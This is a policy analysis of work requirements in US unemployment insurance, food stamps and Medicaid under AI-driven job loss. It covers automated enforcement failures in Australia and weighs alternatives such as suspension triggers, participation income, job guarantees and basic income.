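In October 2026, Senate Democrats proposed allowing 52 weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A uniform rise in unemployment to 7.5 percent would not trigger that provision.

How many people would follow Maria's path depends on the scenario. In slow reallocation, most would find work before October, but a sizable minority would not. Even in late 2025, with unemployment below 5 percent, roughly a quarter of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more. In concentrated loss, someone with 20 years' experience processing claims might have to start over in an occupation such as nursing assistance, and many training courses last longer than the three-month time limit. In a lasting shortage, many more people would reach the limit still out of work.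 Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance exists to replace income temporarily and was not designed for major structural changes in the labor market.

### People who never reach unemployment insurance

Many people would have no unemployment insurance from the start, which would put them where Maria was when hers ran out. States fund unemployment insurance from payroll taxes on employers, so it usually excludes freelancers and other self-employed people, of whom there were about 16.5 million in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. Claimants also need enough recent earnings, generally over a 12-month period. That rules out nearly all new graduates, people returning to work after an illness or years of caring for a relative, and some part-time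 workers.

The clearest change in the payroll data is among new graduates. If AI reduces employment mainly because firms hire fewer beginners, the first people affected will have no unemployment insurance to claim, because they will never have had the job.

A 23-year-old who graduates in May and finds no job can get food stamps for three months. Medicaid counts half-time study as meeting its requirement, so a graduate who applies in June can rely on classes taken in May, but one who applies in September cannot. Many graduates can reduce the loss by staying on a parent's health insurance until they are 26 or by moving back home, if their parents can afford it.

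Even people with a work record often go without unemployment insurance. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 75 percent of unemployed people did not apply for it in 2022. In the survey behind that figure, 55 percent of those who had not applied thought they were ineligible, and 17 percent expected to find a job soon. Fortune also reports that only about 55 percent of applicants receive benefits, which implies that about 14 of every 100 unemployed people were getting payments. Many of the other 86 were not entitled to them because they had quit or were looking for a first job, so the figure reflects the program's narrow eligibility rules as much as its poor performance. The share also varies by state. *Boosting Economic Resilience*, by NELP, a group that campaigns for low-wage workers, puts it below 9 percent at the low end.

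Low coverage makes displacement harder to notice. In 2020, weekly unemployment claims rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, according to NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), and Congress responded by opening benefits to the self-employed and adding weeks. But graduates who are not hired don't file claims. In the year to early 2026, new claims stayed between 200,000 and 250,000 a week while unemployment rose from 4.2 to 4.4 percent. A slow loss of entry-level jobs could go on for years without the kind of surge in claims that led Congress to act in 2020.

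### Applications written by AI

Job-search rules have always relied on job applications taking effort. In Petrongolo's account of Jobseeker's Allowance, a higher application quota makes some claimants search harder and leads others to stop claiming, and both responses depend on applications being a burden.

Suppose a careful job application takes an hour, so a claimant who must submit five a week spends five hours on them. If a chatbot can adapt a résumé and write the letter in two minutes, the same quota takes ten minutes, and a quota of 50 takes less than two hours. A claimant with no interest in working can meet either, so officials can learn almost nothing about effort from the number of applications, even if they raise the quota.

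Requiring more applications also makes hiring harder. In the town with 100 jobseekers and 20 vacancies, employers would receive an average of 25 applications per job if each person sent five, and 250 if each sent fifty. Employers would probably respond by filtering applications with software or hiring people their staff already know, and long-term claimants tend to have fewer such contacts. Applications are already increasing quickly. LinkedIn told The New York Times in June 2025 that it was receiving about 11,000 a minute, 45 percent more than a year before, although AI may not explain the whole increase.

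The same tools help people whom search tests have treated badly. In the 1920s, British officials refused many honest claimants who could not describe their search well. Someone who writes poor English can now use AI to send a competent letter and keep a tidy record of it. If AI makes the paperwork easier for everyone, fewer people will lose benefits for doing it badly.

Agencies can still impose conditions that software cannot meet for the claimant, such as the meetings that Restart and Nevada's reviews required. But a one-hour meeting with each of six million more unemployed people would take about 3,300 full-time employees a year, not counting preparation, and offices would have to hold these meetings when they were busiest with new claims.

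### Software that checks the claimant

State agencies are also adopting AI. New Hampshire plans to use it in eight ways in its unemployment insurance program, including to help explain the program to claimants, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. The state says each use is meant to support its staff, not replace them. Most of the people Nebraska cut off from Medicaid at renewal had missing documents, so software that could find a payslip or a diagnosis without asking the enrollee would prevent harm.

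When nearly everyone complies or is exempt, even fairly accurate software produces many false alarms. Suppose it checks 100,000 people, 95,000 of whom comply or are exempt, roughly the share in Arkansas, and it is right 95 percent of the time about both groups. It would correctly flag 4,750 of the 5,000 who fall short and wrongly flag 4,750 of the other 95,000. Half of the people who get a warning letter would therefore have done nothing wrong but would still have to prove it.

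In a lasting shortage of jobs, more people would fail the work requirement, so a smaller share of the software's flags would be mistakes. The software could therefore look more accurate, even though fewer of the people it flagged could find work.

### Australia's automated penalties

Australia has tried automated enforcement on a national scale. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people on unemployment payments must agree to a plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. Private companies under government contract set these duties for most claimants, and almost a third report online instead.

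A claimant who misses a duty without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After several points, staff assess whether the claimant can meet the plan. If so, the next failure costs the claimant one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the claimant must wait four weeks and reapply. Three months of full compliance clears the record.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the government suspended these duties nationwide, and it restored them in stages from June. Like Britain, it acted without waiting for an unemployment trigger. It also nearly doubled the payment for a time, so the effect of the duties cannot be isolated from this period. In April 2020 the department's technical staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty stage for too long.

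The more serious problem followed a change in the law. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cut or cancel a claimant's payment after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, so that they could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon. The software was not changed to match. It still canceled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and nobody considered whether that was the right response.

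The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. The policy staff had assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. More than three years after Parliament ordered the department to adopt protections for people using its digital services, it had not done so. A separate review by the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

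The people affected were a small share of a caseload of about 700,000, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 percent of them were Indigenous, compared with 16 percent of people using the employment service. By December 2025 the department had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445. The ombudsman also found that officials often overturned the private companies' decisions, and that the system suspended payments in the penalty stage before claimants could explain.

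The ombudsman goes too far in arguing, in the second report, that most of Australia's 652,300 jobseekers are unlikely to find lasting work however hard they try. The ombudsman's reason is that unemployment is already close to the lowest rate the economy can sustain without rising inflation. But that rate doesn't show whether the same people are out of work from year to year, and many of them will find jobs as others lose theirs. The first report's claim that a significant number will not is easier to defend, and it would apply to many more people in a lasting shortage of jobs.

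Easing a work requirement in a jobs crisis would involve the same kind of change that went wrong in Australia. Officials would have to update the software as well as the rules, perhaps county by county and month by month. Nevada has already had a similar problem, when it wrongly cut off food stamp recipients whose waiver still applied.

On 26 October 2026 Australia restarted two of the paused powers, which let officials cancel a payment when someone fails to get back in touch within four weeks and suspend it when someone refuses work. The department, DEWR, expects the rest to resume in early 2027. Its secretary promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to restart each power only once satisfied that the decisions and the software would follow the law. Campaigners are not convinced, and the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations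 alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that officials canceled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under these rules before the pause.

A tribunal case from July 2026 shows how someone who has just lost a job can lose benefits over a missed deadline. *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who claimed unemployment payments on 17 June 2025. The agency approved his claim on 21 July and canceled it two days later because he had not agreed to a job plan within 28 days of an interview. Going by these dates, nearly all of the 28 days had passed before the agency told him that he qualified.

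## Proposals for work conditions when jobs run short

If AI removed a large share of jobs, governments could keep work requirements as they are, suspend them while jobs are scarce, accept other kinds of contribution, offer a job to everyone they require to work, or pay benefits without conditions. Maria, the hypothetical claims clerk who loses a $900-a-week job in January 2027, would fare very differently under each. Under current rules, her unemployment insurance ends in June, her food stamps on 1 October and her Medicaid in January 2028.

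### Keep the conditions

Supporters of the present rules expect new jobs to replace the old ones. *The End of Work?* (2026), a Faster, Please! article from the American Enterprise Institute, cites research by the economist David Autor and others that found roughly 60 percent of American workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. Demand also tends to grow when production gets cheaper. For example, more people make special effects for films now than before computers could generate them. On this view, a work requirement keeps people moving towards the new jobs. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, the conservative commentators Solon and Gramm argue that earlier programs did little for workers in such transitions and raised costs for society, and that similar programs could now leave millions idle.

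The figure for new occupations covers more than 80 years, while the food stamp limit is three months. It also does not show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones, and British miners mostly did not. Solon and Gramm have a point about some past programs, since basic education for American welfare recipients cost a lot and achieved little. But Nevada's 2009 reviews of unemployed people, which combined a job search requirement with help finding work, saved more in benefits than they cost.

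Work also has value beyond pay. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites a poll in which 67 percent of Americans said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. These findings are a strong reason to help people find work, but a weaker reason to stop their food stamps when they can't. The review also reports that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. One plausible explanation is that nobody expects them to work any more. If so, a rule that treats joblessness as a personal failing could make unemployment more harmful when jobs are scarce.

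The strongest case for work requirements is political. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute asked more than 2,000 adults whether people without disabilities should have to work, "or be actively seeking work", to receive welfare benefits. According to the Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn't Gotten the Memo* (2026), 75 percent were in favor, including 45 percent strongly, and 22 percent were against. Almost 80 percent of Wisconsin voters approved a similar statement in 2023, and a YouGov poll that year found support from 64 percent of Democrats.

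But in both the April question and the Wisconsin ballot, looking for work was enough to meet the requirement. Maria would meet that condition by applying for jobs, yet her food stamps would stop on 1 October however many applications she sent. The April poll is therefore clearer evidence of support for a job-search requirement than for the 80-hour rule. Only about a third of respondents had heard of the recent expansions, and the question did not cover what should happen if there were too few jobs.

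Both parties have proposals that keep a job-search requirement. On 9 November 2026 the Labor Department proposed requiring everyone on unemployment insurance to complete at least five job-search activities a week. Many states now require two or three, and only four require five, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* (2026). The department wants consistent rules and stronger ties between claimants and the labor market. But if chatbots can write the applications, meeting a higher quota would be weak evidence that someone is trying to find work.

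Senate Democrats want to give unemployment benefits to more people and raise the amount they receive while they look for work. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of insurance and replace 75 percent of past wages, up to a state maximum. Maria would receive as much as $675 a week instead of $350, and could keep her benefit while looking for a 20-hour part-time job. States would have until January 2028 to comply, which is too late to help her.

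The bill also creates a jobseeker's allowance for gig workers and others whom the insurance system misses. *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, in which the allowance is $250 a week for 26 weeks. New graduates could claim it if they were actively looking for work.

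Another part of the 2026 bill offers "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the other bills on AI and jobs also focus on training. A benefit reserved for workers displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. If Maria's employer said it had closed her office to cut costs, she could hardly prove that software had replaced her. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility among the difficulties of a separate AI program and recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone.

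### Suspend the conditions when jobs are scarce

FRAC, an anti-hunger group, argues for suspending work requirements on the grounds that "People cannot work in jobs that do not exist." It wants Congress to use the Farm Bill to restore food stamp waivers for places with too few jobs. It adds that where a waiver lifts the time limit, training programs can serve people's career plans instead of being used to meet the 80-hour monthly work requirement.

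States have to request waivers of the food stamp work requirement, and from October 2027 many states will have to pay part of the program's cost. Requesting a waiver would then raise a state's own costs. Waivers that took effect automatically when jobs ran short would remove that conflict of interest.

Policymakers have mostly chosen delays with fixed end dates instead. On 9 November 2026 a group of senators asked for a two-year delay to the Medicaid work requirement, citing a Congressional Budget Office estimate that more than five million people would lose coverage (Office of Senator Raphael Warnock, 2026). The six-month delay that the administration granted states a few days later would not help Maria, who would keep her coverage until January 2028 anyway. A two-year delay would help her, but it would end in January 2029 whether or not there were jobs by then.

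The food stamp studies support suspending work conditions, because the time limit removed many people from the program without measurably raising employment. The Nevada trial is evidence against suspending all of them, since a meeting and a referral helped claimants even when unemployment exceeded 12 percent. A government could therefore suspend time limits and sanctions during a shortage but keep inviting people to meetings and referring them to employers.

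### Which measure should trigger a suspension

Suppose a district has 1,000 residents aged 25 to 54. Of these, 800 have jobs, 35 are looking for work and 165 are doing neither. Employers cut 50 jobs, vacancies fall from 28 to 17, and the number of jobseekers hired each month falls from ten to eight. The table shows how four possible triggers would respond if all 50 people who lost their jobs looked for work, and how they would respond if 30 of the 50 gave up looking.

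| Measure | Before the cuts | All 50 look for work | 30 of the 50 give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| Employment rate (share of residents with a job) | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Vacancies per jobseeker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Job-finding rate (share of jobseekers hired each month) | 29% | 9% | 15% |

The unemployment rate appears every month and people understand it, but it falls when jobseekers stop looking for work. Governments can also lower it by moving people into work programs or onto sickness benefits, as happened in East Germany and the British coalfields.

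The 2025 Senate bill shows how to make an unemployment trigger more sensitive. It would have added 13 weeks of unemployment insurance when the state or national rate reached 5.5 percent, or when the national three-month average rose at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The second test would catch a sudden slump early but miss a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rose from 4 percent by 0.4 points a year, it would never meet the second test and would take almost four years to reach 5.5 percent.

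Under the same bill, the extra weeks increased in steps, to 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent. Steps avoid the sudden loss of all help that a single threshold would cause when the rate slips just below it. With unemployment at 7.5 percent, Maria could have drawn insurance for 65 weeks, until about the end of March 2028, but she would have had to search for work throughout.

Unlike the unemployment rate, the employment rate does not change when a jobless person stops searching, so it is better suited to a long shortage. But it counts someone with a few hours of delivery work as employed, and it falls when people choose to study, raise children or retire. Limiting it to ages 25 to 54 removes most students and retirees, but also most of the new graduates who may be the first to lose out to AI. Faster, Please! suggests that people in a very rich economy might choose to work less, which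 could set off an employment trigger without a job shortage. Jobs created by the state would also raise the rate, so a large work program could restore the conditions before private employers were hiring.

Vacancies per jobseeker comes closest to measuring whether there are enough jobs, but the ratio also rises when people stop looking for work. Some advertisements may not lead to a hire, because employers can leave old ones online or collect résumés for later. Openings for nurses would do little for a claims clerk. The main federal vacancy survey publishes figures for states but not for counties, so it could not show that a particular town is short of jobs.

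The job-finding rate covers only people who look for work. If the agency followed everyone who had lost a job, including those who gave up looking, the rate in the example would be 9 percent in both cases. States already hold most of the wage records they would need, but those records arrive months late and leave out cash work. The rate also falls when more of the claimants are hard to employ. A strict work requirement could raise the rate by driving away the people with the worst prospects, which would make the requirement look justified. To prevent this, an agency could follow everyone who started a claim in a given quarter, whether or not they stayed on benefits, and compare them with similar claimants from earlier years.

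No single measure is reliable enough, so the best design is probably to suspend work conditions when either the employment rate or the job-finding rate falls well below normal. Using two measures would cause more unnecessary suspensions, but judging by the Finnish and Dutch experiments, these would probably do little harm for people with poor job prospects. A suspension that comes too late leaves people without food or insurance.

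In a lasting shortage, such a rule would let Maria keep her food stamps after 1 October without documenting any hours. Once the trigger switched off, she would have three months to find work. If AI had removed jobs only from her occupation, the general measures would barely move, and she would lose her food stamps on the same day as under current rules. A separate job-finding rate for each occupation could protect her. But officials would face disputes over who belonged to which occupation, and small numbers of workers would make the rates unreliable.

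### Count care, study and volunteering

In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income. The state would pay a basic amount to every adult who took part in society in an approved way, regardless of their other income. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, quote his list of who would qualify. It includes employees, the self-employed, people too ill or disabled to work, and unemployed people who are available for work. It also includes people in approved training, approved volunteers, and people caring for children or for elderly or disabled dependents.

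In *The Case for a Participation Income*, Atkinson (1996) proposed a payment to supplement social insurance and reduce reliance on means-tested benefits. He made it conditional on participation because he thought voters would not accept an unconditional payment.

The economist Daniel Susskind proposed something similar in *A World Without Work* (2020), which predicts that AI will leave much less paid work. The book-summary service getAbstract describes his "conditional basic income" as a basic income with community service attached, and cultural work could count as service. Pérez-Muñoz argues in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities* that a payment with such a condition may meet neglected social needs better than relying on people with a basic income to volunteer.

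The main difficulty with these proposals is checking whether people comply. De Wispelaere and Stirton consider a rule that asks for ten hours a week of work, study, charity or care. Officials can confirm wages from payroll data and study from enrollment lists, but no register records who looks after a parent at home. Officials would have to inspect people's homes or take their word. Some people would set up charities or sign up for courses with no real content just to qualify. A looser rule, such as one requiring "socially valued activity", would leave each decision to a caseworker's opinion. A complete list of approved activities would be too long for most claimants to understand.

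De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government has three unattractive options. If it barely enforces the condition, it is paying something close to a basic income. If it accepts only activities that are easy to check, the condition becomes close to an ordinary work requirement. If it strictly enforces a broad condition, it burdens both officials and claimants.

American experience supports their concern. The Medicaid requirement already accepts volunteering and half-time study and exempts many carers, but nearly everyone who met it in Nebraska did so through income the state could find in its records. According to FRAC, Michigan's governor has asked for $104.1 million and 589 full-time posts to run both the food stamp and Medicaid requirements.

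The Earthbound Report's *What is a participation income?* (2016) says Atkinson estimated that only 1 percent of people would fail his condition, and asks whether it would be worth checking everyone to find that 1 percent. Suppose a million people could each receive $500 a month. Excluding 1 percent would save $60 million a year. If each check took an hour of staff time at $40, checking everyone once a year would cost $40 million, and checking twice would cost $80 million, more than the saving. If officials also wrongly refused 1 percent of those who qualified, 9,900 people would lose the payment, almost as many as the 10,000 they meant to exclude.

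Supporters could reply that the condition is there to win votes, not to save money, so light checks would be enough. De Wispelaere and Stirton doubt this compromise would last, because people who want a real work requirement would press to tighten it. Congress, for example, tightened the food stamp time limit by extending it to older adults and parents of teenagers and removing most of its waivers.

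Under a participation income of $500 a month, Maria would receive the payment while employed and keep it after losing her job. She could qualify by being available for work or by training as a nursing assistant. She might lack proof, however, if she spent her days helping an elderly neighbor. If officials judged her availability from a record of job applications, she would face much the same test as she does on unemployment insurance.

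### Offer a job to everyone required to work

Another proposal is that a government that requires work must employ anyone who cannot find a job elsewhere. Common Dreams' *Work Requirements for Medicaid Imply a Federal Duty To Hire*, an article from the debate over the 2025 law, makes this argument and suggests jobs such as helping older people at home, tutoring children and maintaining parks and trails. The article acknowledges that this would be expensive and would complicate the system further, and it favors separating health insurance from employment altogether.

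A real job offer also shows who is willing to work, and Germany's Constitutional Court has let the state withdraw a whole benefit only when someone refuses one.

In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen introduced the Ready to Work Act, which would use federal money to create temporary paid jobs. Brown (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* that the bill is for the two million long-term unemployed Americans. At $15 an hour, full-time wages for two million people would cost about $62 billion a year, not counting supervision, materials or any savings on benefits. If six million more people needed such jobs, wages would cost about $250 billion a year. Critics of job guarantees argue that a government could spend the same money on higher cash payments or better public services.

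A cheaper version would forbid officials to cut anyone's benefit until they had offered that person a suitable place. A state that could not organize enough places would keep paying benefits. This would control spending and protect people in towns with few charities or employers. But states might offer poor placements, so the law would have to set standards for pay, travel and the kind of work. Argentina's local governments had trouble supervising even 20 hours of work a week.

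The public job schemes helped few people find ordinary jobs sooner, so the best reasons for this approach are income, useful work and wellbeing. Lock-in, where participants search less for ordinary jobs, would be a smaller problem in a lasting job shortage than when workers are slowly moving into new jobs. However, the schemes would find it harder to provide useful work.

Maria would get a job offer when her insurance ran out at the end of June. Suppose it was for 20 hours a week in a public clinic at $15 an hour. She would earn about $1,300 a month, and her roughly 87 hours of work would meet both the food stamp and Medicaid work requirements. She would still have half the week to look for a better job. She could lose her benefits by refusing the offer without good reason or failing to turn up, but not because no employer would hire her.

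### Pay without a condition

The remaining option is to pay benefits without asking for anything in return. Before the current AI boom, the historian Robert Skidelsky argued in *Playing by the Rules* (2013) that automation was making it impossible to earn a living by hard work, and that governments should therefore pay everyone a basic income so that people would not have to.

The Washington Examiner article lists several proposals from 2026, none of which mentioned a work condition. In April Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, called for a "universal high income" through federal checks as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies and use the proceeds partly for direct payments. President Trump later suggested that AI companies would give the public a share.

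### Does everyone owe a contribution?

The main moral objection is reciprocity. The philosopher John Rawls held that people who surf all day in Malibu should support themselves without public money. The political theorist Stuart White developed the objection in 1997, but held that the duty to contribute applies only where economic institutions are "sufficiently fair" in the opportunities and rewards they offer (quoted in Allègre 2024, *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*).

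In a job shortage, Maria may apply everywhere she reasonably can and still not be hired. Under White's limit, a duty to do paid work would then be hard to defend, because she has not had a fair chance to contribute that way. But she may still be able to study, volunteer or care for someone, so White's argument does not lead directly to an unconditional payment. De Wispelaere and Stirton note that he has endorsed a participation income several times. White's argument would also support a work requirement that came with a decent job offer.

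Karl Widerquist, who defends basic income, accepts that an unconditional payment may let some people live off others' work. According to Allègre, Widerquist thinks that this is a much smaller injustice than a labor market in which some people must work or starve, and that a guaranteed income would therefore reduce exploitation overall.

Philippe Van Parijs rejects the duty on other grounds in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He argues that everyone has an equal claim to the value of resources that nobody alive created, such as land, and he adds jobs to these resources. If a job pays more than an equally capable person would accept to do it, the holder receives the difference as an "employment rent". Suppose Maria's old company pays its remaining clerks $900 a week, while she and others would do the work for $600. Each clerk then receives a rent of $300 a week. Van Parijs would tax such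 rents and share the money equally, including with people who prefer to surf.

Job losses from AI could strengthen or weaken this argument. The rents would grow if wages held steady while more people competed for each job. But if wages fell to $600, the rents would disappear and the gain would go to the company's owners and customers. A public stake in AI companies would then be a better way to share it. Van Parijs's argument does not depend on mass job loss, and he and Vanderborght stress that they do not base their plea for a basic income on the claim that "the robots are coming".

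The social policy scholar David Piachaud objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between voluntary and involuntary unemployment. According to a summary of Piachaud's view by BIEN, a network of basic income supporters, people who choose not to work value their leisure at least as much as the lowest wage they could earn, so it is hard to see why others should compensate them for not having a job. This objection does not apply to Maria, who wants a job, and it would apply to fewer people as jobs became scarcer.

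Allègre argues that common ownership of land might give everyone a right to use it without giving anyone a right to live off the income that others earn from it. He also thinks that visible free riding would weaken support for redistribution and so hurt the poorest people. He proposes paying the benefit first, presuming that recipients contribute, and imposing sanctions only when someone plainly refuses to. Where jobs are scarce, this would work almost like an unconditional payment, because officials would find few refusals to sanction.

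### The cost of an unconditional payment

Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year. If a half share in AI companies funded this, the companies would have to distribute about $6.5 trillion in profits a year, around a fifth of current US output. A dividend of $1,000 a year would require them to distribute about $540 billion. Taxes could also fund a basic income, and higher earners would return much of their payment through those taxes.

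Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, doubts that the gains from automation would ever fund a basic income, because of capitalism's incentives for production and its principles for deciding who receives income. Even if Congress taxed AI profits, the money might arrive years after the first jobs were lost.

The Finnish and Dutch experiments give some reassurance about employment, but not about a permanent national scheme. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* also concludes that cash alone would not replace what people lose with their jobs, and recommends alternatives such as volunteering, civic roles or state jobs.

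If Maria received $1,000 a month with no conditions, she would not have to prove that she met a work requirement. She could take the 12-hour-a-week shop job, which has too few hours to meet the food stamp requirement, and keep the payment. Her income would be about $1,780 a month before tax, more than her unemployment insurance paid. But if Congress abolished food stamps and Medicaid to fund the payment, one illness could leave her worse off. Her main risk would be a smaller payment, either because Congress cut it or, if it were a dividend from AI profits, because those profits fell.
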